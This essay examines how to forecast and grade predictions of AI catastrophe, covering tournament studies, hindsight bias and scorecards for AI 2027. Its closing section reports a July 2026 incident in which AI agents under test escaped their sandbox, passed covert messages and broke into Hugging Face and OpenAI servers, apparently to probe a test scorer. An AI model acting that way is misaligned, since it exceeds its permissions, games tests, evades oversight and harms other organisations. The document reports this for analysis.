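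The question on a million accidental deaths followed by a weak response (CX50) scored highest, at 6.34% of the maximum. The question on AI locking people out of money, voting or movement (CX30) scored 3.55%, and the one on developers shutting down a power-seeking AI (ZA50) scored 1.59%. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%, and one on language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

Some of the team's advantage came from choosing among its questions rather than from interviewing experts. To check the selection process, the team had included two questions drawn at random from those both sets of judges had put in the bottom half. These averaged 0.14%, about the same as the popular questions' 0.12%. The selection process also wasn't very reliable, since the team had dropped CX50 based on the quick forecasts and only added it back for a later survey.

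The top of the ranking is also fragile. One superforecaster gave CX30 a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. CX50, which only seven people rated, also ranked high because of one person's strong opinion. ZA50 had broader support and beat other questions 87% of the time when the team repeatedly resampled the answers. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

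The study surveyed eleven worried experts, but only four to six of them rated any one question, so a larger sample might produce a different list. The superforecasters all thought extinction from AI was very unlikely, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of scepticism. Many forecasters found conditional forecasts difficult and at first gave logically impossible answers. For example, someone who gives a warning sign a 10% chance, and extinction a 50% chance if the sign appears, can't put the overall chance of extinction at 1%, because the first two numbers imply at least 5%.

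The experts expected to learn much more from later events than from earlier ones. Their answers gave questions resolving by 2030 an average score of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 (p = .043). The superforecasters saw little difference between the two sets of questions.

Several signs together can be much more informative than one. Seven of the sceptical superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of answers to CX30, CX50, ZA50 and a question about whether extinction-level pathogens were becoming feasible. By then their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four answers were yes and fall to about 0.3% if all four were no.

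### One compound question or several simple ones

CX50 scored highest even though it combines harm with the response to it, which makes it a poor question for finding out which stage of a forecast failed. That combination probably explains much of its score. A million accidental deaths might frighten governments into making AI safe, and a weak response matters less if nothing terrible has happened. A forecaster who learns that the deaths occurred and the response was weak can rule out the more reassuring explanations.

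Forecasters still have reason to ask separate questions, because the answers together are always at least as informative as the answer to the compound question. Someone who knows the answers to all the parts can work out the compound answer. In the payments example, the trigger question alone scores only 10% for A, while the compound question about a halt that spreads scores 45%. If A learns separately whether a halt happened and whether it spread, A gets the same 45% and also knows where the chain stopped.

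The two aims therefore conflict only when there is room for just one question. An organiser might rate questions one at a time, keep the highest scorers and discard the parts. Rating the whole set of stage questions together would be better.

### Two groups look for a decisive question

Rosenberg and colleagues brought their two groups together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group had eleven experts, and the sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. Participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, while the median concerned participant put in 31.

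The discussion hardly changed their forecasts. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk received after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

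The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild." The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

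One example compares a sceptic called Blake, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, with a concerned participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so they would disagree more. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought this second outcome was more likely, so on average the gap between their estimates would shrink by about one percentage point. Most of the expected agreement comes from concerned people lowering their estimates if METR hasn't found these abilities by the end of 2030.

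A single question can sometimes bring people who disagree this much far closer together, although the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that there probably isn't one, because otherwise they would already disagree less. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves imagine Alice, who gives extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused extremely fast economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happened would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The 5% result shows that the real groups, unlike Alice and Bob, also disagreed about what the early events would mean.

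The questions that each group found most informative might predict how opinions will change, but they aren't stages of a catastrophe. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would learn most if well-known alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers.

The groups also disagreed about dates. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. They gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. A sceptic who expects the danger to come centuries from now has little reason to change their mind because of how much or how little happens in the 2020s.

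### When a disaster might lower the risk

An early disaster can raise or lower the probability of a later one. It shows that the danger is real, but it may also frighten people into doing something about it. Worried experts in the study by McCaslin and colleagues thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if the events in CX30 happened than if they didn't. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why these experts were so confident, since a shock might lead governments to take AI more seriously. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect lockouts to provoke a useful response. It added that the concerned group in the other study would worry less after a series of deadly AI disasters, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

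How early AI disasters changed forecasts of a later catastrophe depended on how long people thought about the question. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about "escalating warning shots," in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Before considering these events, the group concerned about AI risk put the probability of catastrophe at about 25%. Their median forecast if the events occurred rose to 37% when they had about ten minutes for the question, but fell to 17% in a version that allowed about an hour.

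Participants were similarly divided about what rapid economic growth would indicate. Ten of the 22 said that catastrophe would be more likely if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. One concerned participant would then put the probability of catastrophe at 60%, because such growth would mean that AI was extremely powerful. Another would put it at 1%, because the researchers' question counted only production under human control, so growth would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI.

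People can easily explain an event afterwards as support for almost any view. A forecaster who hasn't written down the probability of the later stages before the trigger happens can treat a contained accident as proof of danger or as proof that society copes.

### The tournament's first results

If people who forecast the near future well also tended to agree about extinction, we could give their view more weight. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides the first substantial test of whether they do. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results.

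Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
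| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results all reflected the same improvement in language models, so they weren't independent. If they had been, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one. Treated as roughly one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by between about two to one and four to one. This is a real advantage, but it applies only to the question of how fast AI improves.

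The climate results make the AI experts' more accurate forecasts less impressive. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, experts by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. The AI experts may have understood something that superforecasters missed, or they may just have expected a lot from their own field, as specialists commonly do.

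Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, including the risk from AI. This corrects the earlier finding that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried about AI. A good record on the resolved questions gives no reason to prefer the sceptics' estimates or those of the alarmed participants. However, there were only 38 questions, and many could be predicted with a simple rule, so the institute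 could have missed a modest correlation.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one. Neither answer would directly test whether AGI leads to a disaster.

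### Capabilities and harm

These results might mean that early stages are weak evidence about a catastrophe, or that forecasters have asked too much about what AI can do and too little about the harm it causes.

The tournament's AI results fit the second explanation well, because all four were about performance on tests. Superforecasters could be wrong about every benchmark and still be right that banks, hospitals and governments would contain the damage from an AI accident. Popular forecasting sites have a similar bias toward capabilities. When McCaslin and colleagues labelled questions by topic, 48% of the labels on the popular questions were for AI capabilities or investment and 7% were for harms. For their own questions the figures were 36% and 20%, and the two questions that superforecasters rated highest were both about harm.

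However, Rosenberg and colleagues did ask about harm, and they found no question that would close much of the gap. A question about cyberattacks had no value for the median sceptic and almost none for the median concerned participant. The escalating disasters would have raised the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the sceptics gave them only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, so the question scored just 0.01% of the maximum for that group.

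That score is low because value of information multiplies the size of a change of mind by the chance that the change will happen. A shocking but unlikely event therefore gets a low score, even though it would be important if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags." Anyone designing an early-warning system should do the same, because a list ranked only by value of information could leave out the disasters that would most alarm a sceptic.

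Both explanations are partly right. Benchmarks were a poor test of beliefs about catastrophe, but questions about harm will also reveal little in years when no serious harm occurs.

Questions about propagation may be the most useful to add. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. A real accident can test that in a way a benchmark can't, because people either contain it or fail to. If an AI system halts one bank's payments and the other banks keep working, a concerned forecaster who expected the failure to spread has reason to worry less. If it spreads to banks that had prepared for it, a sceptic who trusted those preparations has reason to worry more.

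## How partly correct predictions come to be counted as successes

If two forecasters both wrongly remember having predicted an accident, neither will learn anything from it. Psychologists have found that people often misremember their forecasts in this way. Even a written forecast can get more credit than it deserves if the person who made it also grades it.

### What people remember predicting

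In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they gave Israeli students a list of fifteen possible events for each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong, and asked them to estimate the probability of each. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, and then to say which events had happened.

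About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the groups were small and chance could just about explain the difference. Only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they thought hadn't happened. So someone who warns of many dangers will probably remember being surer than they were about the ones that came true.

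Psychologists call this hindsight bias. According to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), more than 800 papers have dealt with it, on subjects from labour disputes to terrorist attacks. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes other experiments by Fischhoff, in which people who knew the outcome of an event couldn't ignore it even when he told them to. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a later experiment in which such an instruction helped. Participants gave the actual outcome a 59% chance when judging with hindsight, and lowered this to 49% when the researchers told them to judge from foresight. Writing the probability down beforehand is still much safer.

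### Explaining a failure away

People make excuses for wrong forecasts even when the forecasts are written down. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and studied how they reacted when they were wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes two of their defences, that the event almost happened (the "close call") and that it will happen eventually ("off on timing"). CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book adds bad luck. Other experts said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, that an outside shock had interfered, or that they had made the safer mistake.

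Forecasters' excuses for failed predictions can be true. A person who predicted that Canada would break up could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, in which 49.4% voted for sovereignty. A person who expected the Soviet Union to survive could say that the plotters of the August 1991 coup might have saved it if they had been more competent. But people whose forecasts come true rarely add that they were nearly wrong, so accepting these excuses biases the record in forecasters' favor.

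Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. He asked them in advance how likely an event was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He could then calculate from these answers how much each expert's confidence should change once the outcome was known. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of their view, and gives a coup a 20% chance if that view is right and a 60% chance if the rival view is right. If the coup happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 57%.

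According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount they should have when a result surprised them, while experts who explained most things with one big idea ("hedgehogs") changed theirs by 19%. In the coup example, a typical fox would end up about 67% sure of the theory and a typical hedgehog 76%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

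### Changing what the words meant

In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct," 17 partly correct and three wrong. The 12 were off by a year or two, but he counted them with the 115 to get a success rate of 86%.

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009. The fastest supercomputer that year performed fewer than two million billion. Kurzweil replied to critics that Google was in effect a giant supercomputer and could reach the higher number. He may have been right about Google's total computing power, but few readers in 1999 would have thought the prediction meant many data centres added together.

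Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers independently grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they judged about half right and half wrong. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong gave 34 volunteers a list of 105 statements, and they judged more than half clearly false. Being right half the time about technology ten years ahead is quite good, but much less impressive than 86%. The difference comes mostly from who graded the predictions and how they divided the book into separate claims.

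Small changes in meaning also matter when a prediction contains a number. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, by August 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a blog post from October 2025, compared this with a score of 70% on a revised version of the test. After a reader pointed out the difference, its author treated the two versions as interchangeable. But one AI model scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while another dropped from 38% to 31%. The prediction may have been about right, but nobody can tell exactly how close it was.

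### Choosing the hits

Business writers often credit Shell with foreseeing the 1973 oil crisis. In October of that year, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab countries cut production and stopped selling oil to the United States. By January 1974 the official price of Gulf oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to $11.65.

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, warned the company's managers in 1972 that oil-producing countries would soon have good reasons to limit their output. One group of his scenarios described a resulting crisis and linked it to 1975, when a price agreement was due to be renegotiated. Another group described a world without a crisis. Wack included it largely to show how much luck avoiding a crisis would take, and one of its scenarios needed three "miracles."

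Shell deserves credit for understanding why producers would restrict supply, which many of its competitors did not understand, but not for predicting the war, the embargo or the date. Wack gave no probabilities, so we can't score his scenarios as forecasts. If prices had stayed low, an admirer could have cited the scenarios in which no crisis occurred as a success.

A complete list of predictions is the best protection against counting partly correct ones as successes. Since 2018, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has included predictions for the next twelve months, which its editors grade a year later. So far they have counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half a hit.

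State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists its editors' best predictions. One is an American backlash against data centres, although the full prediction was that the backlash would sway certain elections in 2026. Opposition to data centres became a campaign issue, but its effect on the results was unresolved when the editors graded the prediction, so they recorded a partial hit. The page discloses this, but readers who only skim the list may think the whole prediction came true.

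Giving half points for partly correct predictions can make a forecaster look much more accurate. The editors counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among their ten predictions from 2025. Counting each partial hit as half a point raises their score from 20% to 45%. One partial hit predicted that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump did issue an order against state AI laws, but the editors found no such ruling.

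The half-point rule also rewards people for adding unlikely details. Suppose a prediction has two independent conditions, one 90% likely and the other 10% likely. Both will occur only 9% of the time, but exactly one will occur 82% of the time, so the prediction earns half a point on average. A forecaster who published a hundred such predictions could still report a score of 50%, even though about 91 of them would not fully come true.

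### Late, on track and correct

The State of AI Report's editors score their predictions strictly by date, because they hold that a forecast must be able to fail by its deadline. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They recorded a miss in 2019 and kept it as a miss even though chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

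The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) treats lateness as slower progress than predicted. In February 2026, the forecasters estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. They chose an averaging method that gave a lower figure than the alternative, which would have given 75% or 84%. They also openly reported their misses, such as their prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when it reached only 74.5%.

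In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Using the observed pace of progress to set new dates is a reasonable way to revise a forecast, and it is more useful than the excuse that a prediction was "off on timing." But it can make failure hard to recognise, because any progress gives a positive pace and therefore a new date. At 30% of the predicted speed, the same events would come between 2031 and 2034. The forecasters say one should also check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely," but they don't explain how to tell.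 A forecaster who uses this method should name a pace below which the scenario has failed, and still record the original date as missed.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to 70–90% of the predicted pace. It also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so some of the rise may come from the shorter list. Dropping them makes sense for estimating current speed, but not for judging how accurate the scenario was. The forecasters disclosed the change. They also admitted that the scenario's mid-2026 section was "more of a miss," since the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as they had described.

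*Checking in on AI-2027* was more lenient, calling the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" because the scores arrived only about a month late. For SWE-bench, it counted a result of 82%, which an AI model reached by using extra computing power to try several answers at once. But a month's delay was significant because the scenario's authors had made the predictions only about four months before the deadline. One reader also objected that even a hardened sceptic would hardly have expected a larger error. If so, the result gave little reason to favour the scenario's authors over their critics.

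The phrase "on track" causes a similar problem. An independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* listed 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Only 14 of the 53 predictions (26%) were confirmed. A prediction that is on track hasn't come true yet. The tracker also has no category for failed predictions. It labels a prediction that misses its date "behind," which suggests that it will come true later.

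The same difficulty arises with *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race between the United States and China. Two years later, one scorecard rated three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. An admirer could count only the four graded predictions and claim a success rate of three out of four. But two of the three "on track" verdicts concern trends that haven't finished, and the pending predictions include the essay's most important claims, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

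Its author graded one claim as wrong because Aschenbrenner had expected freely available AI models to fall far behind, but the best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the leading American models. A reader replied that the very best models were still proprietary, so the miss wasn't clear. The author had graded the claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, and had said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the verdict. A researcher produced another scorecard with Anthropic's AI model Claude in March 2026, which instead listed revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The highest estimate when the scorecard was produced was $60 billion, but the deadline was still months away.

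### Which stages the scorecards test

A forecaster can grade every item fairly and still mislead readers if the items test only what AI can do and readers take the results as evidence about a catastrophe. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project commented on nine passages from the scenario, which are listed below with the stage each one tests.

| Prediction for 2025 | The project's verdict | What it tests |
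|---|---|---|
| AI assistants can order food or use spreadsheets but struggle to find users | Seems correct | Capability and use |
| Coding agents begin to work like employees | Fairly accurate | Capability and use |
| Agents are impressive but unreliable | Broadly accurate | Capability |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead | Its lead is more like 0–2 months | Competition |
| A new model is especially good at helping with AI research | Helps a lot with coding, less with the rest | Capability |
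| Companies keep updating their models after training | Seems right | Company practice |
| Models are good hackers and could help terrorists make bioweapons | Strong at helping human hackers; bioweapons on track | Capability |
| Companies train models to follow a written set of rules | Already true at publication | Company practice |
| Models in real use cause no incidents as extreme as in 2023–24 | Possible counterexample | Trigger |

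Only the last one tests the trigger, and none tests propagation or the societal outcome. The 15 quantitative predictions don't test those stages either. Seven were about computing power, and the rest were about things such as test scores, revenue and how much AI speeds up AI research.

For the trigger stage, the scenario predicted that chatbots would no longer do anything as extreme as telling a user to die, unless somebody had encouraged them to. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. Users had provoked some of this, so the forecasters weren't sure that it counted. If it did, they had underestimated how badly AI systems would behave that year. The grading predates the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which is a much better test of this stage.

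The passage about written rules is an example of an easy item because, as the forecasters noted, companies were already training models this way when the scenario came out. If the forecasters had simply added up the correct passages, this one would have counted as much as a correct prediction about hacking.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows how correct predictions about one stage can raise confidence in predictions about another. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had helped with the scenario's timelines and had expected slower progress than its authors did. A year later, the update's writer found an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and its hacking skill was a side effect of training it to code and reason, as the scenario had described. The writer concluded that later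 parts of the scenario had become more likely.

That may be right, but it depends on which later parts. A model that finds software flaws could make a trigger more likely, because a later model might exploit them without permission. This ability is weaker evidence about whether companies could contain an attack. The writer also cites a test in which Mythos broke out of a restricted environment after researchers told it to. The test showed ability but wasn't a trigger, because the researchers had asked for the breakout. To its credit, FutureSearch admits that it couldn't measure how many of the scenario's details were right, and it moved its own forecast for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

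Some of the parallels were also loose. In the scenario, AI companies dismiss or sideline employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the military's terms, and a judge blocked the designation. Both involve politics and safety, but the dispute did not fulfil the prediction that employees would lose their jobs.

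There is some direct evidence that accuracy in forecasting AI capabilities doesn't carry over to forecasting their effects on society. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. These are their median answers to four of the questions.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
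| Score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were almost exactly right about both tests, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. Four questions are too few to establish a general rule, and the respondents did worse on some other tests. Still, the survey is a good reason not to assume that someone who predicted AI's abilities also understands how society will react. Kokotajlo has acknowledged a similar mistake in a 2021 scenario, where he expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has turned out to be.

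The AI Futures Project also found that its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a member of the team suggested that it should perhaps have left this measure out, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a good reason to leave it out of an estimate of the speed of AI progress, but it is one of the few graded items about society, so dropping it would make the scorecard even less informative about the later stages. A reader proposed grading it separately, which would solve the problem.

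### The sceptic's version

Sceptics can make the opposite error by treating the absence of a catastrophe as proof that every part of the warning was wrong. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. Suppose somebody gives that catastrophe a 20% chance by the end of 2030, but only a 1% chance by the end of 2026. Reaching the end of 2026 without it would be only weak evidence in favour of a sceptic who had ruled it out, because the sceptic's forecast made that outcome only 1.01 times as likely.

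Even after the deadline, the absence of a disaster is little evidence about whether the early stages happened. Forecaster A put the chance that an AI system would halt a bank's payments (the trigger) at 80%, and the chance of the whole disaster at 20%. If A learns only that the disaster didn't happen, A's probability that the trigger happened should fall from 80% to 75%. To find out whether A was wrong about the trigger, a sceptic has to check whether an AI system halted a bank's payments.

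Sceptics can also pick out the worst number on a scorecard. After the February grading, a blogger argued that the most important measure was how much AI speeds up AI research, which stood at 17% in the AI Futures Project's calculations. The forecasters replied that the figure was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the measure's value at the start of the scenario. Its growth since then was close to what they had expected, and the blogger corrected the post.

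A sceptic's predictions need the same scrutiny as an alarmed forecaster's. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders. It also says that AI will not have taken many jobs outside a few fields, and that language models will still make mistakes no five-year-old would make. The post deserves credit for including a date and some claims that could prove clearly wrong, such as that by July 2027 nobody will be able to use AI to make a 2025-quality video game in a month.

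Other parts of the prediction would be easy to defend whatever happens. A single silly error would confirm that models still make childish mistakes, even if they had surpassed most scientists by then. The author allows for programmers losing work because of hype but not because of what AI can do, so anyone judging the prediction would have to tell the two causes apart. If AI outperforms most programmers but companies keep employing them, the prediction about jobs will be right and the one about ability wrong, and the sceptic shouldn't use the correct prediction to excuse the wrong one.

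### Fixing partial credit in advance

Most of these disputes are about what a partly correct prediction is worth, which forecasters can settle before they know the result. The alarmed forecaster and the sceptic might agree on these rules for the questions about bank payments:

> **How we will grade the forecasts.** Every question and probability on the original list stays in the published results. A question resolves yes only if everything in its text happens by its deadline. If an event is later or smaller than the question specifies, or otherwise different, the forecaster earns credit for it only through a probability they gave it in advance. A question does not count as a yes before it resolves, even if events seem to be heading that way. We score the trigger, propagation and outcome separately, and credit for one does not count towards another. Two people who made none of the forecasts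 grade each question without seeing the forecasters' names or probabilities, and a third decides if they disagree. Anyone may publish a new forecast, but it does not replace the old one.

The rule about smaller events replaces half points with probabilities. Suppose forecasters A and C divide the possible length of the longest AI-caused payment failure into three ranges.

| Forecaster | Under 6 hours, or no failure | 6 to 24 hours | 24 hours or more |
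|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 20% | 10% |

If the longest failure lasts 20 hours, the result favours C over A by two to one, because C gave it twice the probability that A did. A will still be tempted to say that the prediction was almost right. Forecasters can handle late events in the same way, by giving separate probabilities for a failure by the end of 2028, in 2029 or 2030, and after 2030.

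A quicker method is to set an easy target and a hard one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for five kinds of AI ability. For each, it gives one task that AI has about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and another with about a 20% chance. If any AI that can manage the hard task can also manage the easy one, these estimates imply about a 60% chance that AI will manage only the easy one. Partial success then has a definite meaning, and the forecaster can be wrong by expecting either too much progress or too little.

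An organiser who compares two forecasters' probabilities instead of counting hits doesn't need to penalise easy questions. Suppose an alarmed forecaster makes twelve predictions. The alarmed forecaster and a sceptic both give ten of them 99%, and all ten come true. The alarmed forecaster gives each of the other two 60%, the sceptic gives each 10%, and neither comes true. Counting hits, the alarmed forecaster can claim a success rate of 83%. But the ten easy predictions don't favour either forecaster, and the other two, if independent, together favour the sceptic by about five to one.

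## A test case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Within days, people were saying that old warnings about AI had come true, though nobody had agreed beforehand on rules like the ones above. Whether the warnings had come true depends on what the models did, what the people who gave the warnings had written, and how far the damage went.

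### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI model has to use a known software flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. To find out how much its models could do, the company left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It ran many copies of the models, called agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

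According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to reach the internet in May, while the company was training an experimental model. They also found ways to leave each other messages in a system that stored software packages. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who later handled the problem didn't understand how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the system. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the system, but by 8 July the agents had internet access again and a new message board.

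Agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests in response to an alert on 19 July. Its staff linked the tests to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

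Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives later figures from OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including some from its security monitoring. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

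Other companies soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had found that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four such cases. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

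### How the story changed

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and it described one model as a "pre-release model." Many people guessed this was GPT-6. A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

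Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

According to the investigators, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to look up solutions. They had already worked out how to produce the right flags, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. In fact, it only checked the flag. In its August account, OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, though it also describes the agents' worry about the scorer.

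If someone had predicted that an AI model would hack a company to steal test answers, the forecast would have looked exactly right in July and doubtful by the end of August.

### The people who had seen it coming

An Associated Press story in the Inquirer, *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment*, described the disclosure as vindicating researchers who had warned for years of existential risks from AI. Nate Soares called it a "warning shot," and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it a "wake-up call."

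Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face wrote that the attack fitted the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. It assumed that somebody was using AI agents to run a hacking campaign cheaply. In fact nobody had ordered the attack, which made it a different scenario, and a more alarming one for people worried about losing control of AI.

A reader commented under the disclosure that this was the plot of *Terminator 3*, in which a military AI spreads through the world's computers and starts a nuclear war. The real agents did get out onto the internet, but the film can't count as a successful forecast because it gave no probability and the nuclear war it depicted didn't happen.

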